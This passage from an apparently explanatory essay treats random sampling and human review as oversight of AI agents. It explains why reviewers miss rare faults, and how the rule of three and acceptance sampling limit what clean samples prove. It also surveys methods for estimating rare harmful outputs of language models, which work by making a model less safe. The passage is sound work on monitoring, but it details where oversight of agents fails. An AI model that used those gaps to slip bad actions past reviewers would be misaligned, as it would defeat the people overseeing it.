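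The prevalence effect links p to d, so part of any improvement in the agents is lost because reviewers miss a larger share of the faults that remain. The loss usually seems to be small. Among 1,000 mammograms of which half show cancer, Evans's radiologists would miss 60 cancers. Among 1,000 of which 1 per cent show cancer, they would miss three. Missed cancers therefore become 20 times rarer when cancers become 50 times rarer. The balance may be worse for very rare faults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. At either threshold, about one item per thousand bags would get through.

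A low d does little visible harm while p is also low, or while the missed defects have yet to cause trouble. That may be why repairs to AI-written code have not yet obviously risen at the company that He and colleagues followed, despite thinner review there.

### Can attention be restored?

Telling people to concentrate probably achieves little. Wolfe argues in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that we have surprisingly little voluntary control over how we search for rare things. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which filming searchers improved their detection overall but left the prevalence effect as large as before. Rewards weakened the effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

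The risk of losing one's job over a missed fault might do more than a camera and a small reward. But radiologists are already accountable for the cancers they miss, and those in Evans's clinic still missed 30 per cent. They had five to 30 years of experience, which suggests that training is a limited remedy. In a 1993 experiment that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones.

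Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help searchers detect rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including pairing them up and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection was interrupting the work with bursts of displays in which targets were common and searchers got immediate feedback. It also increased false alarms. Airports do something similar when they project fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and then tell the screener that the threat was a test.

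Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering such items through the work would help as much as showing them in one burst. The 102 participants, all students, looked for a T among Ls, and 10 per cent of the 250 real displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted displays with feedback helped them find more of the real Ts, whether the planted displays came in one burst or were spread out, and this time false alarms didn't rise. In a later experiment, people looked for both a T and an O. The benefit depended on how often the planted items matched the real target, so planting one letter did little to help people find the other.

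A company could do the same by planting faulty pull requests among the real ones, and its reviewers would probably get better at spotting faults of that kind. But it would have to guess what its agents will get wrong, and the planted items would take up review time that is already short. Having a second person review each item would also take time, though in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

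Planted items may be more useful for measuring attention than for restoring it. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to audit their radiologists. A software company could likewise estimate d by counting how many planted faults its reviewers caught, at least for those kinds of fault. It needs that estimate before drawing conclusions from a sample of its agents' work, because every defect a reviewer misses is recorded as a sound item.

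## What can checking a random sample prove?

The software company's five reviewers can carefully read 30 of the day's 200 pull requests. If they choose those 30 at random, they also learn something about the 170 they don't read. To work out how much, we can first assume that reviewers notice every defect in what they read.

Suppose a share p of everything the agents produce is defective. A pull request picked at random is then sound with probability 1 − p, and n random picks are all sound with probability

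(1 − p)^n

If the defect rate is 1 per cent, a day's 30 checks will reveal no defects 74 per cent of the time, so finding none in one day is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The chance of finding none is still 37 per cent with 100 checks, and falls to just under 5 per cent with 299.

To plan a sample, the company decides how large a risk, α, it will take of finding no defects when the defect rate is really p. It then needs (1 − p)^n ≤ α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

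n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

If α is 5 per cent and p is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the company needs 299 clean checks. To rule out a defect rate of 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995. At 30 checks a day, the first sample takes ten working days and the second takes 100, or about five months. Raising confidence takes far fewer extra checks than ruling out a lower defect rate. Cutting α from 5 to 1 per cent increases the first sample only from 299 to 459.

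Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, solve the same equation for p. After n clean checks, the highest defect rate still compatible with the result is

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

This is the *zero-failure bound*. Carter and Woolson had small medical trials in mind. Up to 31 per cent of patients given a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin can expect permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent.

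At 95 per cent confidence the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. Doctors know this as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 5 per cent.

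### What the 95 per cent means

If the defect rate were 1 per cent or more, a random sample of 299 items would contain no defects at most 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that 299 clean checks give a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 1 per cent. That chance also depends on how plausible a rate of 1 per cent or more was before anyone checked, which the calculation doesn't include.

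Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, think that ignoring prior knowledge is a mistake. Their example is a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new one has a reaction. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent, or 12 times the old one's. But suppose doctors expected the two dyes to be about equally risky, and were already 95 per cent sure that the new one's risk was below 0.75 per cent. Combining that belief with the results from the 167 patients lowers the upper limit to 0.11 per cent.

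That is a large gain, but it depends on the doctors' starting belief being reasonable. Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of starting belief matters a great deal when the data contain no failures. Even among starting beliefs that statisticians regard as neutral, the upper limit for the dye ranges from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. Doctors had long experience with the old dye, but a company that has just installed a new agent may have nothing comparable, and its managers may be too optimistic. The cruder bound has an advantage for such a company, because an outside assessor can accept it without sharing the managers' opinion of the agent.

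Using the bound can also be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's false-positive rate was as high as the rule of three allows, the chance that she had the disorder was under 2 per cent. With the paper's average estimate of that rate, the chance was 5.3 per cent. Assuming the worst about the test made a real illness look less likely. A company could make the same mistake with an automated monitor that has never raised a false alarm if it judges the first alarm using the highest false-alarm rate the rule allows.

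### Why the sample hardly grows with the output

The formula for n doesn't include the number of pull requests the agents produced. If 1 per cent of the items on a list are defective, a random pick has a 1 per cent chance of finding a defect, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. The length of the list matters only because reviewers don't check the same item twice. Each sound item they set aside slightly raises the share of defects among the rest, so a short list needs somewhat fewer checks.

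Plant inspectors work with the exact figures, because they have to judge shiploads of fruit from a few boxes. The international standard for this, IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) (the IPPC is the International Plant Protection Convention), includes tables of the sample sizes needed for 95 per cent confidence:

| Items in the list | Clean checks needed to rule out 1% | Clean checks needed to rule out 0.1% |
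|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 2,950 |
| 200,000 or more | 298 | 2,972 |

An inspector has to check more than a quarter of 1,000 items to rule out a 1 per cent rate, but only about one in 670 of 200,000 items.

This is the strongest reason to think that volume alone does not defeat assurance. Suppose the company's agents go from 200 pull requests a day to 2,000, and it hires nobody. Naito's coverage ratio falls from 0.15 to 0.015, which looks disastrous. But the five reviewers can still complete 299 random checks in ten working days, and if all are clean they can still rule out a defect rate of 1 per cent. They know as much about the defect rate as they did before. (They know less about the number of defects, since 1 per cent of ten times the output is ten times as many.)

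Reviewing a fixed share of everything, such as 5 per cent, is therefore a poor rule. Five per cent of 200 pull requests is ten, and ten clean checks are still consistent with a defect rate of about a quarter. Five per cent of 20,000 is 1,000, and 1,000 clean checks are enough to rule out a defect rate of 0.3 per cent. IPPC makes the same objection to sampling a fixed proportion of each shipment. A company should choose the defect rate it needs to rule out, then calculate how many checks that takes.

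### Rejecting good work and accepting bad

So far the sample has contained no defects, but reviewers will sometimes find one, and the company has to decide in advance what it will do then. Factories faced this question a century ago. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how a buyer could decide whether to accept a whole batch of goods, or *lot*, after inspecting part of it. In this method, called *acceptance sampling*, a plan consists of a sample size and the largest number of defects the sample may contain for the lot to pass.

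Under any such plan, the inspector may accept a bad lot, which is the *consumer's risk*, or reject a good one, which is the *producer's risk*. A plan of 299 checks with no defects allowed keeps the consumer's risk low, since it passes a process with a 1 per cent defect rate only 5 per cent of the time. But it also rejects an excellent agent, with a defect rate of 0.1 per cent, about 26 per cent of the time, because 299 checks will often include one of its rare defects.

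Allowing a defect or two reduces this problem, at the price of a larger sample:

| Defects allowed | Checks | Working days for five reviewers | Chance of passing a 1% process | Chance of rejecting a 0.1% process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 10 | 5% | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 16 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 21 | 5% | 3% |

A larger sample can reduce the total number of inspections. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, consider lots of 1,000 pieces from a factory whose usual defect rate is 0.45 per cent, where the buyer wants to catch lots with 3 per cent defective. With 75 checks and no defects allowed, the buyer rejects 28.7 per cent of the factory's normal lots. With 170 checks and two defects allowed, the buyer rejects 4.2 per cent. Someone then inspects every remaining piece of a rejected lot, so the 75-check plan averages 340 inspections per lot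 and the 170-check plan averages 205.

An overloaded company can't copy that last step. Dodge and Romig designed their tables for products where inspecting every piece is practical at any time. If ten days of agent output fails its test, the company's five reviewers would need more than three months to go through all 2,000 pull requests. The company could instead send the whole lot back to the agents or delay the release. If it wouldn't do either, the reviewers have no reason to run the test, because a failure would change nothing. Acting on a bad sample takes much more work as output grows, even though checking the sample takes hardly any more.

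Dodge and Romig also doubted that sampling was suitable for characteristics vital to how a product works, if inspecting every piece was feasible.

The modern version of these plans is *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, and it adds rules for changing the intensity of inspection. Inspectors are stricter when quality falls, and they can inspect less, or skip some lots at random, while quality stays good. If quality gets bad enough, they stop sampling inspection altogether. ISO intends the system for a continuing series of lots from one supplier using one process. An AI agent's output might meet that condition as long as the developer doesn't change the agent.

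Financial auditors sometimes use a plan with no defects allowed to look for something that should hardly ever occur, such as a forged invoice. In this method, called *discovery sampling*, they make the sample large enough to be likely to contain at least one example if the problem is as common as some critical rate. Finding one leads to an investigation, not an automatic rejection, so false alarms do less harm. Bodkin and colleagues make the same calculation, without using the name, for audits in which AI researchers must explain their own work to an outsider. If the researchers would fail 25 per cent of such audits, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but if they would fail only 5 per cent, the same chance requires 90 audits. Each audit needs a lot of preparation and a long meeting, so when failures are rarer, Bodkin and colleagues would use warning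 signs to pick some of the cases.

### Stopping early

Fixed plans can waste effort. If the first 50 pull requests contain six defects, nobody needs to read the other 249. Dodge and Romig partly solved this by allowing a second sample when the first was borderline. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald went further with a test in which the inspector decides after each item whether to accept, reject or continue.

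Wald's test compares two possible defect rates, say 0.1 and 1 per cent, by keeping a running score of how much better the higher rate fits the results so far. The score starts at 1. A sound pull request is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. A defective one is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the score by ten. If the company wants both risks at about 5 per cent, it rejects when the score reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and accepts when it falls to 1/19.

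If the reviewers find no defects, they can accept after 326 checks. Each defect they find adds about 254 clean checks to the number they need before accepting, and if they find two among the first 185, they reject. On average they need about 410 checks when the true defect rate is 0.1 per cent and about 250 when it is 1 per cent. The fixed plan with nearly the same risks takes 628 checks, unless the reviewers find a third defect and stop sooner.

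Stopping early is legitimate only under rules like these. A team that runs the 299-check plan and draws a new sample whenever one fails will eventually get a pass. Within five attempts, it would have a 23 per cent chance of passing a process with a 1 per cent defect rate. The IPPC therefore forbids inspectors to repeat a sample in the hope of a different result.

Statisticians have since developed methods that stay valid whenever the auditor chooses to stop. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested theirs on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, estimating the share of wrong species labels to within two percentage points with 95.5 per cent confidence. A rigorous method with a sample size fixed in advance needed 4,154 expert reviews. An older stop-anytime method needed a median of 4,021, so the freedom to stop early saved little by itself. The new method needed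 603. It predicts which groups of records are most uncertain, has experts check those more often, and weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. If the predictions are poor, the method saves less work, but the guarantee still holds. A company could likewise check its riskiest pull requests more often and still estimate the overall defect rate, provided every pull request had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

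### Reviewers who miss defects

All of these plans treat a clean verdict as proof that the item was sound. Dodge and Romig state the assumption openly: their mathematics takes it that the inspector never overlooks a defect. For the company's reviewers this is plainly false, but the correction is simple. A random check now reveals a defect only if the item is defective and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p × d, where d is the detection probability. The chance of n clean verdicts becomes (1 − pd)^n, and the rule of three becomes

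p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

IPPC builds the same correction into its tables, whose columns give the infestation rate multiplied by the efficacy of detection. The values of d below are perfect review, the example's careful and hurried reviewers, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands:

| Detection probability (d) | Highest defect rate compatible with 299 clean verdicts | Clean verdicts needed to rule out 1% |
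|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 498 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 998 |
| 13.6% | 7.3% | 2,202 |

The bound depends on n × d, so reviewing faster may gain nothing. If reviewers find about the same number of faults an hour however fast they read, as the inspection studies suggest, then doubling the pace doubles n and roughly halves d. The slower pace is still preferable, because the same error in estimating d distorts the bound less when d is high. A company that assumes d is 60 per cent when it is really 50 per cent will believe it has ruled out fault rates above 1.7 per cent, when it has ruled out only those above 2 per cent. If it assumes 20 per cent and the true figure is 10 per cent, the correct bound is twice the one it calculated.

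Planted faults give only an uncertain estimate of d. Reviewers who catch 30 out of 50 might catch slightly fewer than half in the long run. If none of the reviewers would recognise a certain kind of defect, d is zero for that kind, and a sample of any size places no limit on how common it is. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thorough the detection methods were before asking how many patients took part.

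Reviewers can also reject sound work by mistake. Because the 299-check plan allows no defects, a flawless agent will fail it 95 per cent of the time if reviewers wrongly reject just one sound pull request in a hundred. The company can have a second person confirm each reported defect, which takes little time because there are so few, but confirming the clean verdicts would mean repeating the whole review.

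### What the guarantee rests on

The bound is a theorem, so it holds whenever its assumptions do. There are five:

- The list of outputs is complete. Reviewers can't select an email or a command that nobody logged, so a clean sample of pull requests is no evidence about changes an agent made directly to the live system.
- Selection is truly random. Dodge and Romig describe numbered chips in a mixing bowl. A computer does this easily, but a reviewer who picks "a few at random" will tend to pick short ones, and IPPC warns that inspectors who choose haphazardly may be biased without knowing it.
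- The process is fixed, meaning that the agents go on producing defects at the same rate.
- Defects are independent, so that one bad pull request doesn't make the next more likely to be bad.
- The verdict is reliable, or the company at least knows d.

The company does not need all five for every conclusion. If it wants to know only about the 2,000 pull requests from the past ten days, a random sample from the complete list, with reliable verdicts, is enough to bound the share that have defects. This holds whether the defects are spread evenly or all came from one agent on one afternoon, because every pull request is equally likely to be drawn.

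Independence does matter if reviewers read consecutive changes instead of picking them at random. If 20 of the 2,000 changes are defective and one agent submitted all 20 in a row, reviewers who draw 299 at random have a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they start at a random point in the list and read 299 in sequence, the chance drops below 20 per cent. A busy team might well prefer to read in sequence, which is easier because neighbouring changes often concern the same part of the program.

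Conclusions about next month's output, which nobody can sample yet, require both a fixed process and independence. Assessors usually care most about these conclusions because they are deciding whether to let the system keep running. The company can make its list complete, randomise its selection and measure its reviewers, but it can't ensure that the agents will keep behaving as they did or that next month's customers will ask for the same kind of work.

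## Why can a sample miss the few failures that matter most?

Even if all five assumptions hold, a clean random sample only puts an upper limit on the share of outputs that are bad, and a small share of a huge number of outputs can still be many. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and reviewers check 3,000 of them at random and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, at most about 0.1 per cent of the actions are bad. But 0.1 per cent of a million is 1,000, so there could still be 1,000 bad actions a day.

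There may be no bad actions. Whether a possible 1,000 matters depends on how much harm each one could do. The company can probably accept 1,000 if each wastes ten minutes of somebody's time. But if a single one could publish the customer database, a low rate isn't enough, and the company needs a limit on the number.

Suppose the day's output contains K bad actions and the reviewers check a random fraction f of everything. Each bad action escapes the sample with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them escape is

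(1 − f)^K

This is exact if a computer decides separately for each action whether to send it for review, and very nearly right for a fixed number of checks from a long list. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one bad action, the company needs (1 − f)^K ≤ 0.05, or

f ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

If K is 10, reviewers must check 26 per cent of everything, because the tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.74. If K is 1, they must check 95 per cent. The last column below is based on checks that take one minute each and reviewers who can check for four hours a day.

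| Bad actions to rule out, in a million | Share to check | Clean checks needed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 0.3% | 2,991 | 13 |
| 100 or more | 3% | 29,513 | 123 |
| 10 or more | 26% | 258,866 | 1,079 |
| Even one | 95% | 950,000 | 3,959 |

To rule out a given number of bad actions, reviewers must check a fixed share of the output, so their work grows in proportion to it, even though ruling out a given rate takes hardly any more checks. If the agents go from one million actions a day to ten million, the number of checks needed to rule out ten bad actions rises tenfold, to 2.6 million.

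The problem is worse when reviewers miss some of the bad actions they read. If they read a fraction f of all actions and catch each bad one they read with probability d, each bad action escapes with probability 1 − fd. Even if they read everything, that probability is still 1 − d. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of bad actions could read all million actions, find nothing wrong, and still not be able to rule out three bad ones at 95 per cent confidence. With the 13.6 per cent detection rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they couldn't rule out 20.

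ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a report cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. To rule out that rate, a tester would need to check three million messages without finding the behaviour once. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

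### What a long run without failures proves

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

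In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a computer to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 of them at once would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

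AI agents are much easier to copy than flight computers, and a million copies would finish the same test in just over a year. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made far longer tests feasible. But they added that the main doubts then become whether the test set-up is sound and whether the marking of answers as right or wrong can be trusted. A human reviewer or another model has to mark an agent's work, so running a million copies gives the reviewers more to read.

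Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what to expect from a program that has never failed. Suppose it has run for t₀ hours, its failure rate is constant, and the user began with no idea what that rate was. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. It would have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure only if it had already been observed to do so for a billion hours.

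A user with good reasons to trust the program can expect it to run longer without failing. But Littlewood and Strigini show that to expect a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test, the user must have more or less expected that before the test. The developer's record adds only a little confidence. If all ten of its earlier products met the standard, and the user knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12.

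Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. The common faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, increasing testing nearly 12-fold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, which would be about once a year across 5,000 copies. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program whose failure rate fell steeply over its first six repairs. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

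They also warn against deriving a tiny failure rate from the assumption that programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed that three teams each write the same program and that the computer use the majority's answer. If each version fails independently once in 100,000 hours, two should fail together only about once in three billion hours. But if two actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system was about 300 times safer than it was. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicted.

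How much anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence available. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when they objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit from their earlier paper. High volume helps when failures are always noticed. An agent that takes a million actions a day completes three million trials in three days. If no failures appear, and any failure would have been noticed, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. This works for website outages but less well for leaked passwords, which can go unnoticed. In both cases, the company learns about a failure only after it has happened.

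### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A tester can learn more from each test than whether the model passed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request today may still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying with it tomorrow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most likely words, it complied with 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them.

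In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these hidden probabilities to forecast risks in a much larger set of requests. They estimate each test request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, and keep the ten highest. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The far end of this plot is nearly straight for many kinds of distribution, so they fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

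As an invented example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then have an exponent of about 1.8, or a 1.7 per cent chance of producing the behaviour. A tester with only 1,000 requests would probably never see a request that risky.

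Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. In 72 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure. That rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

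A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean sample gives no estimate at all. The greater worry is the straight line, which rests on only ten points. If a few requests belong to a much more dangerous group that the test set happened to miss, those points will not show it. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, but people trying to misuse a model have every reason to make theirs different. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, so they did not count other ways of giving the same advice. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of requests, but they tested it over at most three orders of magnitude.

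Another approach is to make the failure common and then correct the estimate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, then collect its harmful answers. They weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 10 per cent of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give those same answers, the original model's failure rate is one in 10,000. This technique, called *importance sampling*, matched the results of direct testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

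A weighted estimate made with a deliberately worsened model depends on that model failing in the same ways as the real one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports cases where this didn't happen, using insecure code from Qwen3-8B after extra training had made such code rare. On one task, the worsened model never wrote the faulty programs that the real model occasionally wrote, and the estimate was about one-eightieth of the true rate.

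Their own method also worsens the model, by reversing the effect of the safety training and going further in the same direction. It then measures how quickly failures become rarer as the reversal weakens, and extends that trend back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the true rate, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each batch needed about 1,000 labelled outputs, while direct testing can take hundreds of thousands. This method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line all the way back to the real model. On one task it evidently didn't, and the estimate was only an eighth of the true rate. The tests covered one small model and short pieces of code.

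Testers can also approach a rare failure in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model write very long answers. They took the tenth of their prompts with the longest answers, generated variations that produced answers at least as long, took the top tenth of those, and repeated the process. Three such steps reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. Multiplying that by the share of the last group that reaches the target length gives a lower estimate. With 3,700 tests, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reach 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) about three times in 10,000. Direct testing would have found about one case in 3,700 attempts.

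This assumes that severe failures have milder versions that happen first. Very long answers do, but an agent may delete a database without any milder failure beforehand. The result also depends heavily on the prompts. When Eshra and colleagues built their artificial prompts from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100, and they caution that none of the estimates is a rate users would see. Ordinary rewording can change an estimate even more. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, a paraphrase raised a model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

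Liu and colleagues take their steps within a single answer. They pause the model partway, copy the unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, and divide each original's weight among its copies so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is right on average however badly they choose which answers to copy, but bad choices make any one run unreliable.

For an assessor, underestimating the probability of a rare failure is usually worse than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimation methods on very small models, using events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often returned zero because they never found the event. Another tended to overestimate, and it did best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily.

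Before using any of these methods, testers need a definition of the failure and a way to recognise it. A company can use them to find out how often its agents write a known kind of insecure code, but not to find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Checking where the stakes are highest

Financial auditors deal with rare but costly errors more simply, by checking large items more often. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor treats every dollar in the accounts as a separate item. Suppose a company records $10 million in invoices. The auditor picks every 33,333rd dollar from a random starting point, 300 in all, and examines the invoices those dollars belong to. A $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be examined as a $100 one, and any invoice of $33,333 or more is certain to be examined.

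If all the sampled invoices are correct, the rule of three applies to dollars. The auditor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the recorded value, or $100,000, is false. Many small invoices could still be false, but the auditor has a limit on the total amount, which is usually what the client cares about.

A company could check a larger share of the agent actions that could do the most damage. Suppose 10,000 of the day's million actions move money, delete data or change who has access to what, and ten of these are bad. If reviewers choose 3,000 actions at random from the full million, they have a 3 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the ten. If they choose all 3,000 from the 10,000 risky actions, the chance is 97 per cent.

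The gain depends on recognising dangerous actions before anyone reads them. Monetary-unit sampling has the same weakness, because it relies on the recorded amount. If someone enters a $100,000 debt as $100, the auditor will almost certainly miss it. The risk of an agent's action is harder to judge than the size of an invoice. A command to delete a customer table looks dangerous, but `python3 setup.py` looks routine and can delete the same table. If only five of the ten bad actions are in the risky group, reviewers who check only that group still have an 83 per cent chance of selecting at least one, but no chance of selecting any of the other five.

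The company should therefore keep some checks for actions that look harmless. If it uses 500 of its 3,000 checks on these actions and finds no problems, the other 990,000 actions could still include more than 5,900 bad ones.

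## What happens when the outputs vary and keep changing?

The classic sampling plans came from factories that made one product by one process. A general-purpose AI agent may fix a bug, refund a customer and redraft a contract within the same hour. A month later, its owner may give it different work, or its developer may replace the model. Random samples can still support conclusions about such an agent, but the assumptions behind the zero-failure bound need adjusting, and each adjustment adds a new assumption.

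### Rare kinds of task

Suppose that, as before, 3,000 clean random checks have ruled out a defect rate above 0.1 per cent among an agent's actions. Suppose also that 0.1 per cent of its actions are refunds of more than $10,000. The sample will contain three of these refunds on average, and none 5 per cent of the time. Three clean refunds are compatible with a defect rate of up to 63 per cent among large refunds. If the agent got half of its large refunds wrong, all 3,000 checks would still come back clean 22 per cent of the time.

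The usual solution is *stratified sampling*, in which reviewers divide the output into groups, or *strata*, and sample each one separately. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a study of faults in recorded agent sessions, used it to check its descriptions of what the agents had done. Human reviewers sampled rare categories of event as well as common ones, so that they wouldn't measure only frequent, easy cases.

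To rule out a 1 per cent defect rate among large refunds with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs 299 clean checks, or slightly fewer if there aren't many large refunds. If the agent does 20 kinds of work, doing the same for each kind takes 5,980 checks. But each of the 20 conclusions then has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them at once, the company needs 597 clean checks of each kind, or 11,940 in total. The number of checks grows with the number of kinds of work and hardly depends on how much the agent produces.

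Stratifying can also save work when some groups contain more errors than others, as in the wildlife audit by Lin and colleagues. Labelling mistakes clustered at particular cameras, so they grouped the records by species label and camera station. Targeting reviews this way reduced the number of expert reviews the same statistical method needed from 814 to 603. On a collection of labelled text, the reduction was much smaller, from 293 to 281.

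Like checking risky actions more often, this requires choosing the right groups in advance. A company that sorts actions by the tool the agent used will group $10 refunds with $10,000 refunds, and may not learn that the large ones are different until one goes wrong. It can keep a separate group for work that fits nowhere else, and split that group when it grows.

### Lines, actions and sessions

A defect rate also depends on what counts as one output. In the software company's original figures, its agents write 40,000 lines a day in 200 pull requests, ten of which are defective. If each of the ten contains one faulty line, the defect rate is 5 per cent of pull requests but 0.025 per cent of lines.

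With agents, the difference can be larger. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's actions are bad and it takes 100 actions in each session. If the bad actions are spread at random, 63 per cent of sessions contain at least one. If they are concentrated in a few sessions, as few as 1 per cent do. A supplier could truthfully report any of these numbers. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate also depends on the scoring rule, since a stricter rule produces a higher rate from the same answers.

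A reviewer's errors on single checks also add up when the checks are combined. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of faults in AI search agents, used an automated grader that passed a case only if it met all of several criteria. People rejected 4.2 per cent of the grader's passes on single criteria, but 14 per cent of its passes on whole cases.

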